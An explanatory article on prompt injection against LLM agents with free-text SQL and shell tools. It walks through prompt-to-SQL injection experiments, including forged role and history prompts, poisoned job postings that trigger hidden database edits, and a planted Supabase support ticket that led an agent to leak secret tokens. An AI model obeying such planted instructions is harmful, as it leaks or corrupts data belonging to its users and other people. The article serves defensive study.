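# How free-text query and command tools enlarge the attack surface of LLM agents

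## How a text field in a tool becomes a way to run code

An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) work on a task by calling tools, which are functions that look up a record, send an email, query a database or run a command on a computer. Many agents have a free-text tool, which has a single text field and passes whatever the model writes there straight to an interpreter. The interpreter, which may be a database engine, a Python runtime or an operating system's command shell, runs that text as code. A typed tool runs code that a developer wrote in advance and accepts only values, such as an order number, as arguments.

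A single free-text tool can answer questions that nobody foresaw, but it also enlarges the agent's attack surface, which is the sum of the points and ways through which an attacker can affect a system. The main danger is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of security risks for LLM applications, for the third year running. Recorded incidents are still relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). A free-text tool combines prompt injection with "excessive agency", OWASP's name for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. Excessive agency ranked third in the 2026 list, according to SC Media's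 *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, up from sixth in the 2025 edition.

### The agent loop

A model cannot run anything by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request and another program carries it out. For a shop's support assistant, the loop works as follows.

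1. The shop's application sends the model a customer's message, along with a description of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, for instance the name `get_order_status` and the argument 10482.
3. The application reads the call and runs the matching code.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
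5. The model either emits another call, which returns the process to step 3, or writes an answer for the customer.

The model works from a tool's description and the results the tool returns, and never receives the code behind it. This is also true of the few tools, such as web search, whose code Anthropic runs on its own servers.

In step 3, the application acts on the model's text using its own access rights, which are often wider than those of the person typing. In step 4, the tool's result joins the same conversation as the developer's instructions, and that result may be an email, a web page or a database row that a stranger wrote. The model then produces its next call from all of that text.

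An agent's tools can come from someone other than its developer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard, and an MCP client inside the AI application connects to the server and passes along the model's calls. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from the web security company PortSwigger, stresses that an MCP server is a web API like any other and accepts requests from any client able to send them. An attacker may therefore be able to use a free-text tool on a badly protected server without going through a model. More often, the server is on a private machine and the attacker can reach it only through the model.

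### What each argument can express

Take three tools that a shop might give its assistant: `get_order_status(order_id)`, `run_sql(query)` and `exec(command)`.

`get_order_status` takes an eight-digit order number. All hundred million possible values trigger the same lookup, which searches for one row in the orders table and returns its status. A wrong or malicious number returns the wrong order's status or an error. No number can make the tool return a customer's address, because the developer wrote no code that returns one.

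`run_sql` takes a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. In the query, the model can name any table, combine tables, filter and total their rows, and, if the database allows it, change or delete them. `exec` takes a shell command, which can start any program on the machine, read and write files, and open network connections.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes both designs. Function tools take arguments that the developer declares field by field, with a type for each, while custom tools accept an arbitrary string from the model. The guide's sample custom tool is named `code_exec` and has the description "Executes arbitrary Python code." A developer can restrict the string with a grammar, but the sample has none. The guide also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments the application already knows. If a customer has already selected an order, for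 example, the developer can define `submit_refund()` with no parameters and supply the order number in code. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also prevents injected text from changing the order number in the call.

Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes a real tool that works like `exec(command)`. The model supplies a command string, and the developer's application runs it in a shell that stays open between calls, so files, settings and the working directory carry over. The page includes sample code that checks commands before running them, but warns that this check is meant only to catch obvious mistakes. For real control, it recommends isolating the whole session in a container or virtual machine.

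Free-text tools are useful because a typed tool can answer only the questions its developer expected. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, a paper on database agents, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) object to predefined queries because developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. A fixed set of queries would poorly serve an analyst who wants to compare the sales outlook of two products, then break the answer down by region, then plot it. The case for free text is strongest where the questions are most varied.

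### SQL injection and the prepared statement

Databases were vulnerable to injection long before language models existed. In classic SQL injection, a program builds a query by joining fixed SQL with text a user typed. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives the example of a program that looks up an account balance by appending a customer's name to the end of a query. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database engine receives one continuous string, cannot distinguish the developer's part from the visitor's, and runs all of it.

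CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) warns that attackers can use SQL injection to steal data, tamper with it, delete it or make it unavailable. The two US agencies published the alert after attackers had exploited such a flaw in a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. The remedy, prepared statements, had been available in the MySQL database since 2004.

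A prepared statement is a query that the application sends as a fixed template, with any values supplied separately. The template for an order lookup might read `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?`, where the question mark is a placeholder for the order number. The database engine takes the query's structure from the template alone and treats whatever arrives for the placeholder as a value to compare with the `order_id` column. If a visitor enters SQL there, the engine looks for an order whose number matches that text and finds none. According to OWASP, an attacker "is not able to change the intent of a query".

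That guarantee assumes that a trusted developer wrote the query, and so set its intent, before any untrusted text arrived. Placeholders can also stand only for values, not for table names, column names or sort direction. OWASP says that table and column names should ideally come from the program's own code.

With `run_sql(query)`, the model writes the SQL template. A developer can change the tool so that the model must send the SQL and the values in separate fields. The values can then no longer be run as SQL, which prevents some accidents, such as an apostrophe in a customer's name breaking the query. But the model still writes the SQL after reading the customer's message and perhaps a dozen rows of text from strangers. If any of that text steers the model toward the payments table, the database engine will prepare a query on that table. Separating the SQL from the values doesn't prevent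 this, because the attacker has influenced the SQL itself.

### No prepared statement for prompts

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current models offer no way to draw the same boundary earlier, inside the prompt, between the developer's instructions and untrusted text. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, but a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and no part of that text has a special status. Developers can train models to give priority to instructions, mark which passages are data, or scan for suspicious wording. Each of these makes a successful attack less likely, but none enforces a separation the way a prepared statement does. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete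 fix.

Summers and colleagues reach a similar view starting from databases. Purely syntactic remedies can work for SQL because a well-defined parser processes it, but a model's response to text is probabilistic and depends on what the text means.

Injected text reaches the model by two routes, usually called direct and indirect prompt injection (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker writes or supplies data that the model later reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

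Which route matters more depends on whose access the agent has. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a user whose email assistant has exactly their own privileges gains nothing by attacking it, but outsiders who can email that user have a great deal to gain. If a public chatbot queries a company database under one shared account, its own users can gain from attacking it, because each of them has less access than the chatbot does.

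Summers and colleagues illustrate the indirect route in a database with a hypothetical merchant who sells matcha tea. The merchant puts an instruction to delete the users table into the product's description. When an employee later asks an agent to summarise the products, the agent reads the description and deletes the table. The employee does nothing wrong. The database stores text, returns it on request, and runs a valid command from an account authorised to issue it, so no one has attacked the database in the classic sense.

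Security engineers call a system in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning a privileged component that an outsider induces to use its privileges for them. David C calls the language model inherently confusable and advises designers to assume that a prompt injection can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the tools. An attacker could then look up order statuses through `get_order_status`, but could run any SQL the agent's database account permits through `run_sql`.

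### The overlap of expression and permission

In a simplified model, let E be the set of operations that a tool's argument can express, and P the set that the tool's credentials permit. A call can perform only the operations in both sets, E ∩ P.

Suppose a shop's database has 40 tables. A program can read, insert, update or delete rows in each table, which gives 4 × 40 = 160 pairs of operation and table. Every query runs under a database role, an account with certain permissions. The assistant uses the same role as the shop's website, which can read all 40 tables and insert, update and delete rows in 12 of them. P then contains 40 + (3 × 12) = 76 pairs.

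The argument of `get_order_status` can express only one of the 160 pairs, reading from orders, while the argument of `run_sql` can express all of them. The table shows the overlap under the website's role and under two others.

| Database role | Overlap for `get_order_status` | Overlap for `run_sql` |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 3 tables, including orders | 1 | 3 |
| Reads all 40 tables, changes 12 | 1 | 76 |
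| Reads and changes all 40 tables | 1 | 160 |

The typed tool is limited by both its argument and the role's permissions. If an administrator grants the role too much, the narrow argument still limits the overlap to one pair, and if the role could not read orders, the overlap would be zero. In the `run_sql` column, the overlap always equals the number of pairs the role permits, because the argument doesn't limit anything. Whoever controls the model's output can therefore use any permission that an administrator carelessly grants to the role.

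Counting pairs understates the gap because it leaves out rows and columns. With a table of 200,000 orders, the typed tool returns the status of one order per call, while a single SQL query can return every order, with names and addresses.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* supports treating the two limits as separate, since it lists excessive functionality and excessive permissions as distinct root causes. In its example of excessive functionality, a tool meant to run one particular shell command fails to block others, which is a fault in E. In its example of excessive permissions, a tool meant only to read data connects to the database under an identity that can also update, insert and delete, which is a fault in P. To fix the second fault, OWASP recommends a database account with only the permissions the task requires. A product-recommendation assistant, for example, may need read access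 to one products table and nothing else. OWASP's third root cause, excessive autonomy, concerns the lack of human approval for high-impact actions and has no counterpart in the model.

The model assumes that the typed tool's own code is sound. If the developer of `get_order_status` accepts the order number as text and concatenates it into a query, SQL injection becomes possible again and E grows to the size of the SQL language. Even a correct prepared statement does not check whose order it is fetching. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a shop chatbot that disclosed other customers' details to anyone who supplied an order number.

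For `exec(command)`, P is harder to write down. It includes everything the operating-system account can do, plus everything that any password or key the account can read gives access to. If the shop keeps its database password in a file on the same machine, the command tool can also be used to access the database.

### What changes when the model writes the code

An attacker who hijacks an agent with typed tools can make it call the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong value, but the agent can still perform only the operations that the developer built. A free-text tool removes that limit because the injected text can specify new operations. OWASP gives the example of an agent that has to write some output to a file. If the developer provides a shell tool for this, the agent can also run other shell commands. A tool that only writes files would be enough.

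A string of code can also pack many steps into one call. A single SQL query can join customers to payments, keep the rows above some amount and return the result. In one of Anthropic's examples for its bash tool, Claude uses three calls to install a software package, write a script and run it, but a shell would accept all three steps as one line. Packing steps together this way makes human approval a weaker safeguard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect poor results from asking users to confirm each command, because users would face many commands that only an expert could read, and an attacker could probably make a harmful one look safe.

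A SQL agent also supplies expertise that an attacker would otherwise need. Someone attempting classic SQL injection from outside has to work out how the application builds its queries, which database engine it uses and what the tables are called. An agent that writes SQL already has this knowledge or can look it up, because its job requires it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that the attacker need not supply any SQL, because the agent turns a plain-language request for everything in the users table into a working query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list use by people without SQL or Python skills as a benefit of SQL agents, but attackers without those skills can use them too. An agent of this kind also revises its queries and reruns them until the result looks sufficient, so an error such as a misspelt column name may not hinder an attacker.

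However, a model is less predictable than a database engine, which runs injected SQL every time. A model may ignore or refuse an injected instruction, and experiments have found that success rates differ widely between models. This unpredictability delays an attacker who can rephrase and try again, and it gives the defender a chance to notice the attempts. David C suggests logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

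### Reading, changing, starting processes

The blast radius of a hijacked tool call is everything that the one call can read, change or run. It has three broad levels.

At the lowest level, the call can only read data, but in the invented shop that could expose all 40 tables. In a direct injection the attacker sees the stolen data in the chat window, while in an indirect one the answer goes to somebody else, so the attacker also needs a way to collect it. A heavy enough query can also tie up the database server, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include wasted resources and crashes among the aims of an attack on a SQL agent. Each read can also bring more untrusted text into the conversation. Even if the matcha merchant's agent had been unable to delete anything, the planted description would still have been in its context and could have influenced what it did next.

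At the next level, the call changes data. It might alter a price, mark an invoice as paid, delete a table or add an administrator to the list of users. These changes remain after the conversation ends, and other programs that rely on the database will act on them. In the invented shop, the website's role allows such changes in 12 tables.

At the highest level the call starts processes on a machine. An attacker who can do this over a network has remote code execution, the ability to run programs on someone else's computer. The attacker is no longer limited by the database, but by which files the operating-system account can open and what it can reach on the network. `exec(command)` begins at this level. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine an assistant that organises a user's files through an unrestricted shell, and find "a huge attack surface", because any file on the computer might hold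 instructions that lead the model to run arbitrary code. The damage can also extend beyond that computer. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian discuss an MCP server with a tool for running Amazon cloud commands, where a successful injection could give an attacker access to the cloud storage that the server's credentials open.

An SQL tool can sometimes reach the highest of the three levels, as Python and shell tools can, because the database engine is itself a program running on a machine. David C recalls that SQL injection has at times let attackers run code as the database server. OWASP therefore tells administrators to restrict the operating-system account under which the engine runs, and warns that many engines use a very powerful one by default. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that SQL queries need a sandbox (an environment that limits which files, network addresses and processes a program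 can reach) less than Python code does, because SQL is a specialised language and databases have their own access rights. That is a fair comparison of the languages, but it can mislead as a guide to a particular installation. The level a `run_sql` call can reach depends on what the engine lets SQL do outside the database, and on whether the agent's role has permission to do it.

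## Experiments in which chatbots were made to write harmful SQL

Researchers at the University of Lisbon and the research institute INESC-ID coined the term prompt-to-SQL injection (P2SQL) for prompt injection that makes a model write and run harmful SQL through tools like `run_sql`. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues first described it in a 2023 preprint, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues presented a larger study, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025. The same group summarized the work for practitioners in *Words Become SQL*, a 2026 article in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

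### The job-market chatbot

The experiments use LangChain, an open-source framework for connecting language models to other software. Pedro and colleagues chose it because it was the most popular of the five frameworks they considered. A developer supplies a database connection and a user's question, and LangChain answers the question in three steps.

1. LangChain fills in a prompt template with the question, the names of the tables and columns, and a limit on the number of rows. The template tells the model to act as an expert in PostgreSQL, a widely used database engine, and sets out labelled fields for the question, the query, the result and the answer. The model writes the query, and LangChain stops it there, because it would otherwise make up a result.
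2. LangChain extracts the query from the model's reply and runs it on the database.
3. LangChain adds the returned rows to the same prompt and calls the model again to write the answer.

This version, called an SQL chain, runs one query per question. LangChain also offers an SQL agent, which can run several queries and use the results of each to choose the next. LlamaIndex, the second most popular framework, generates SQL so similarly that the attacks worked there too.

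The researchers built a small job marketplace for their tests. Its database had a table of users, with names, email addresses and phone numbers, and a table of job postings. Visitors could ask a chatbot about jobs and submit postings through a web form. The chatbot's database connection could read and change both tables and run any type of SQL statement.

The attacker could use only the chat window and forms available to any visitor in a browser, and did not know the source code or the table names. The chatbot could reveal the table names, because neither framework had anything to stop the model from describing its database. The attacker could then choose a target query and reword the request until the chatbot wrote that query.

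The fully privileged connection is the most debatable part of this design. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, object that access controls are an obvious safeguard and would have prevented many of the attacks. Such controls would block attacks on any table or operation the chatbot doesn't need. But the design does test what the model can be persuaded to do separately from what the database would refuse. Such connections also exist outside laboratories, as Pedro and colleagues write in their magazine article that assistants often hold broad database credentials.

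### Seven attacks

Pedro and colleagues ran each attack 20 times against a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with the model's randomness set to its minimum.

| Attack | Rules in the prompt | Success, SQL chain | Success, SQL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | None | 100% | 100% |
| Change another user's record | None | 100% | 100% |
| List the whole users table | None | 100% | 100% |
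| Delete a table | No writing | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data | Own data only | 100% | 100% |
| Planted text falsifies an answer | Restricted | 100% | 60% |
| Planted text triggers further queries | Restricted | Not possible | 100% |

The attacks without rules used LangChain's default template, which did not forbid anything, so a plain request was enough. The other direct attacks had to overcome rules that the researchers had added to the template. In the attacks with planted text, the attacker put the text in a job posting, and someone else used the chatbot.

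Each 100% figure comes from repeating a prompt that the researchers had already refined until it worked. It therefore measures how reliably a finished attack can be reused, not how many attempts an attacker would need to find one.

### Why rules in the prompt failed

To keep the chatbot from modifying the database, the researchers told it to produce only SELECT statements, which read data, and to output a refusal word if anyone asked it to delete or change something. The rule had some effect, as the chatbot refused when they simply told it to ignore its instructions and delete the users table.

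According to Pedro and colleagues' preprint, a longer message succeeded every time. It gave the model a new role without the restriction and imitated the template's layout, including a fake record of the forbidden command having already succeeded. The model then continued the pattern. Because the model received the real template and the forged one as the same kind of text, a visitor could fabricate a history that only LangChain should have been able to write.

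The rule about private data failed in a simpler way. The template included the logged-in user's number and an instruction to return only that person's rows. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a row belonging to both users at once, and the database returned nothing. When the attacker claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the restriction. The application had a record of who had logged in, but the model relied on text in the prompt, which the attacker's message could contradict.

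Pedro and colleagues accept that more elaborate rules in the prompt would stop more attacks, and they suggest adding examples of requests to refuse, but they know of no method for writing a prompt that is provably secure against every input. A database permission, however, applies regardless of what text the model has read.

### How one poisoned row causes further queries

In the simpler indirect attack, the attacker submits a job description containing a false statement that there are no job postings and an instruction for the assistant to say so. When another user asks about jobs, the model writes a correct query, but the results include the planted description, and the model replies that there are no jobs. This happened every time with the SQL chain and in 60% of runs with the SQL agent. In the other runs, the agent left out the planted entry or listed it as another posting.

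The other indirect attack makes the model write harmful SQL, and it works only on agents that can run more than one query. The preprint describes it step by step.

1. The attacker submits a job description that imitates the end of the agent's work on one question and the start of a new one.
2. Another user asks for the descriptions of all the jobs.
3. The agent runs an ordinary query, which brings the planted row into its context.
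4. The agent takes the planted question as its next task and replaces a third person's email address with the attacker's.
5. The agent repeats the original query and answers the user, leaving out the malicious posting.

The attacker can then ask the site to reset that person's password and receive the reset email. The user who set off the attack typed nothing suspicious and got a normal answer. The attacker never needed to see the conversation, and never did, because the result was stored in the database. A later demonstration with the database service Supabase also started from text that an outsider had stored, this time in a support ticket.

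An attacker cannot make an SQL chain do this, because the chain has already used its one query by the time it reads the row. LangChain's code enforces this limit, so the protection does not depend on the model's judgement, but it also stops the chain from answering legitimate questions that need several queries.

### Seven models and five applications

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on seven models, all from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2, and the openly available Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to run an SQL agent, but were vulnerable wherever they worked well enough to test. Both direct attacks and the falsified answer worked on the other five models, whether they ran as chains or as agents.

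The multi-query attack fully succeeded on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 also changed the email address, but then either mentioned the change in their answer or kept repeating the update without answering. The researchers concluded that this happened because the models had trouble following complicated instructions, not because they detected the attack. A weak model may therefore look safer than it is, and become easier to attack as it improves.

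GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate and needed more complex prompts. In the 2023 preprint, the researchers reported failing to reproduce the multi-query attack on it, but they had succeeded by the 2025 paper. The earlier failure therefore showed only that nobody had yet found the right wording.

The group picked five open-source applications from GitHub, mainly by popularity, and installed them on its own machines to see whether working software had the same weakness. Two outside security analysts each had up to three hours per application. They tried to get past bans on writing to the database, and to use planted text to falsify answers and to trigger further queries. They succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) and attack that could be tested.

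Some attacks could not be tested on certain applications because the applications' design ruled them out. Dataherald blocked write queries in its code, so neither of the two attacks that change data could work on it. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per prompt, so planted text could not cause a second. However, the sample was small and came from an early stage of the field. Two of the five applications came from the same repository, and Na2SQL had 66 stars on GitHub, so the results are weak evidence of how common the flaw was in commercial products.

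The group also automated the search by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 361 prompts written against the job marketplace, 75 of which had worked. The tuned model could try up to 40 prompts in each of the 23 combinations. It succeeded in 9 of the 11 combinations with GPT-3.5 but only 2 of the 12 with GPT-4, for a total of 11, or 48%. The paper describes this as 48% of the red team's attacks, but the analysts had succeeded in 22 combinations, so the tool reproduced half of their successes.

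### LangShield's four defences

The researchers then built LangShield, a set of LangChain extensions containing four defences. The extensions can inspect or alter the prompt before it reaches the model, the query before it reaches the database, and the results before they return to the model.

**Query filtering** parses the model's SQL and checks it against an allowlist, so that only permitted kinds of statement, such as SELECT, get through. It stopped the table deletions, the record changes and the multi-query attack, and took 0.7 milliseconds per query on average. It does not stop attackers from stealing data through read queries or falsifying answers, and an application that has to write data needs a more complicated filter. A SELECT-only rule is also safe only if reading is harmless, which is not the case where a query can reach the operating system, as it could in the Langroid framework.

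Query rewriting replaces each mention of a sensitive table with a nested query that returns only the rows the current user may see. If the model's query selects every email address, the database returns only the one that user may see. The application supplies the user's ID, so claiming to be someone else in the chat has no effect. Rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average and stopped both attacks that read other people's data. It protects only the tables and conditions a developer has listed, and it does not remove text that an attacker has planted in rows the user may read, which on a job site include every posting.

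**Preloading** puts the current user's data into the prompt so that the model can answer without a query. It stopped the same two attacks, but it suits only small amounts of data, because a longer prompt costs more and takes longer to process. A hijacked model can still query the table unless the developer also withdraws its access.

**The guard** is a second model, with no access to the database, that reads query results before the main model does and flags suspected injections. It is the only one of the four that addresses falsified answers. Summers and colleagues state that, ideally, a database agent would not let unsanitised data flow into the prompt. The guard approximates this policy by estimating which data is malicious.

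Pedro and colleagues tested the guard on 60 planted prompts written by the analysts. GPT-3.5 caught 55% of them when it saw only the query results, 88% when it also saw the user's question, and 100% when it first had to write a thought about the results. GPT-4 caught 98%, 95% and 93% in the same three set-ups, so writing a thought first gave GPT-3.5 its best score and GPT-4 its worst. On a larger set of 1,120 prompts, many of them machine-generated variations of the analysts' prompts, the chosen version caught 99.55%, missing five. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results generated by GPT-4.

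None of the attackers was trying to fool the guard, and the researchers acknowledge that a targeted attack might fool it. Someone who can submit job postings can also keep trying until one gets through. The false-alarm result may be optimistic too. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models spot injections in web pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored best among them but wrongly flagged about 14 to 15% of the harmless pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5%, but missed roughly a fifth of the attacks. A table of salaries should cause fewer false alarms than web pages, which are full of legitimate instructions, but support tickets and job descriptions might not.

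The guard is also much slower than the other checks. It needed 147 seconds for the 60 malicious prompts, or about 2.5 seconds each. A small classifier placed in front of it cut the total to 64 seconds. The paper gives the resulting average as 0.43 seconds per sample, but 64 seconds over 60 prompts is about 1.1 seconds each. The classifier avoids a call to the larger model only when it detects an attack, so harmless results, presumably most of the traffic, still go through both.

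Together, the four defences stopped all seven attacks. The preprint included database permissions among its four. The later paper left them out of LangShield because an administrator has to set them in the database, not in LangChain, but it still recommends granting the model as few privileges as possible.

### What newer models do

The Lisbon results all come from models that developers replaced long ago. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in data agents, which answer analytical questions by writing SQL and often Python. They devised 14 attack techniques and wrote 25 attacks for each, tailored to the tables of real test databases. To compare models, they changed only the model inside one open-source agent, DB-GPT. The table gives success rates for five of the techniques.

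| Attack on DB-GPT | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted SQL enters the agent's query | 44% | 48% | 24% | 24% |
| Planted Python or shell code enters a tool call | 48% | 16% | 44% | 68% |
| A long session makes the agent forget a policy | 12% | 12% | 28% | 44% |
| Planted text claims wider access rights | 0% | 16% | 4% | 24% |
| Several permitted queries reveal protected data | 16% | 28% | 32% | 44% |

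No model was consistently the safest. With 25 attacks per cell, 44% means 11 successes and 24% means 6, so small differences between models may be chance. An attack counted as a success if it had any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single reply. On the other hand, the team fixed all the attacks in advance and did not revise those that failed, whereas a real attacker would. The rates are far below the Lisbon team's 100%, but the gap is not evidence of progress, because the rates measure untuned attempts rather than finished attacks.

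The last row of the table also shows a gap in any defence that examines one query at a time. Suppose an analyst may see total tax by region but not individual records, and one region has a single taxpayer. The analyst can use two permitted SELECT queries to get the total across all regions and the total without that region, then subtract to find that person's tax.

Wang and colleagues also tested two commercial services in May 2026. Planted SQL never succeeded against Databricks Genie Code but succeeded in 24% of attempts against Google's BigQuery agent. Genie Code often cited a policy when it refused, which the researchers take as evidence that persistent policy instructions help. But the researchers tested it from outside, under its normal access rules, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the model's own refusals from that of the access restrictions. Both services were much more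 vulnerable to false evidence. When the attacker planted a document that contradicted the correct data or policy, the services gave the attacker's answer in 80 to 88% of cases.

Naik and colleagues tested a LangChain SQL agent with the access control that the Lisbon test application lacked. The agent could reach a private table of social security numbers only when a privileged employee was asking. An attacker without that privilege could not get the numbers by asking the chatbot, so the attacker planted text in a public table. When a privileged employee's question brought up the planted row, the agent could fetch the private data, and a second agent could email it out. The database enforced its permissions correctly, since the employee was entitled to see the private table.

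The team ran this attack 3,000 times on each of five models from 2025. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the data about once in every 4 to 9 questions, depending on the size of the database and whether the attacker knew the table names. GPT-4.1 leaked it once in every 17 to 56 questions, and OpenAI's o4-mini leaked it in only one of the six conditions, once in 500 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked the data in this attack, but when the planted text asked for the private data to be copied into the public table instead of emailed, it complied in one arrangement of the agents, at rates between once in 500 runs and once in 78. Naik and colleagues suspect that its training had made it wary of suspicious emails in particular.

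In their August 2026 study of web vulnerabilities, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques similar to the Lisbon team's on newer models and had no success. Simple demands to ignore previous instructions no longer worked reliably. They did not try to improve the prompts because their own experiment concerned a different tool, which fetches any web address the model gives it. They tried four direct attacks, ten times each, to make the models use this tool to fetch internal administrative pages. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each refused all 40 times, while Meta's older Llama 3.3 complied all 40 times.

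GPT-5.2 therefore refused every attack in one study and failed 48% of the time in another. Differences between the attacks could explain this. A request to open an administrative page is more conspicuous than SQL in a table cell, which can pass for part of the data. The ten trials were also not independent, because they took place in one conversation and the model could read its earlier refusals before each new attempt.

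### Whether refusal can serve as a barrier

Newer models resist attacks more often, at least blunt or familiar ones, but a security boundary also has to stop attackers who reword their attacks after seeing which ones fail.

Chen and colleagues measured how much more often injections succeed against web-reading agents when the attacker can revise them. Injections found on real websites, tried unchanged on seven models, succeeded in 0.5 to 4% of tasks. When an automated attacker could revise each injection, with up to 64 attempts, success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79 and 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something, rather than just distort an answer, did worse against the two strongest models, at 8% and 29%. These figures are closer to a worst case because the automated attacker could review the agent's behavior after each failure,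 which an outsider usually cannot do. The experiment did not involve SQL, but a P2SQL attacker can revise a job posting or a chat message in the same way.

Chen and colleagues also found that models can follow injections even when they are able to detect them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack when asked separately.

Even a very low leak rate can be too high for a database that many people query, because a single leak may expose the whole table. Naik and colleagues point out that a rate of one in 500 could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people. If each employee asks one question a day that brings up the planted row, they ask 500 such questions in five days, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − 1/500)^500, or about 63%.

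Resistance also depends on the model, which the database's owner may not control. A developer who switches to a cheaper model, or whose supplier updates the current one, changes the protection without changing any security setting. Pedro and colleagues therefore call GPT-4's greater resistance "incidental" and argue that systems still need controls outside the model when a query runs. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also warn against treating a model's refusals as a guarantee. The experiments support this view, since the limits that held regardless of wording were in ordinary code: Dataherald's block on writing, Na2SQL's limit of one query, and the container around DB-GPT, which kept every hijack of that agent in Wang and colleagues' tests off the host machine. On each of the other three open-source agents, between 2.7 and 9.3% of hijacking attempts reached the host, the network or files outside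 the agent's workspace.

Training can still make attacks more expensive. *SecPO* (2026) reports that fewer attacks succeeded against a model trained to resist adversarial prompts, and that the median cost of a successful attack rose from $2.56 to $13.20. That is still very low compared with the value of a customer database.

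## A support ticket that could expose a private Supabase table

In July 2025 the security firm General Analysis published a demonstration in which text planted in a row of a Supabase database hijacked the commercial coding agent built into Cursor, a code editor. Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for app developers, and the agent reached the database through Supabase's MCP server, which offers a free-text tool named `execute_sql`. The text reached the agent by a route similar to that of the Lisbon team's poisoned job posting, but this time the attacker wanted to extract data.

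### From the ticket to the leak

General Analysis imagined a company that runs its customer support on Supabase. Customers' messages go into a table named `support_messages`, while a separate table, `integration_tokens`, holds secrets that no customer should see. Simon Willison, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the main steps, and Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* gives the database role behind each. (Pomerium sells gateways that control access to MCP servers.)

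1. The attacker, posing as an ordinary customer, files a ticket through the public support form. The form uses the role `anon`, which can create that customer's own ticket and messages and do little else. The message contains instructions addressed to the AI in Cursor.
2. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent looks up the tables and fetches the newest messages under `service_role`, which can run any SQL on any table.
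3. The planted message enters the model's context. It tells the agent to read `integration_tokens` and post the contents as a new message in the same ticket.
4. The agent writes two ordinary SQL statements, one to read the tokens and one to insert them into `support_messages`. Both run under `service_role`, so the database accepts them.
5. The attacker reloads the ticket page, which shows customers the messages in their own tickets, and reads the tokens there.

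The company's human support staff have a third role, which lies between the other two.

| Who | Database role | Support messages | Secret tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | `anon` | Own ticket only | No access |
| Support worker | A limited support role | Can read and reply | No access |
| Developer's agent | `service_role` | Full access | Full access |

The demonstration used a fictional company, but it is good evidence that the whole attack can work on real products. It doesn't show how likely a particular model is to complete the attack, because neither account reports how often the agent followed the ticket's instructions.

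### Why row-level security did not stop the agent

Row-level security is a set of database rules that limit which rows of a table a role can see or change. A rule on `support_messages` might compare the customer number in each row with the signed-in customer's number. If the table holds 5,000 messages and four belong to that customer, a query for all the messages returns only those four. PostgreSQL applies the rule itself, so rewording the query doesn't help an attacker. LangShield imitates this by rewriting queries outside the database.

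Administrators can also exempt a role from the rules. Supabase's *Postgres Roles* lists `service_role` as a role for "elevated access", which Supabase's API uses to bypass row-level security. Such a role has legitimate uses, such as running a program that reads every customer's rows to send monthly invoices. But when Cursor's agent sent its query under `service_role`, PostgreSQL had no rule to apply. PostgreSQL received only the SQL and the role, with nothing to show that the idea for the query had come from a customer.

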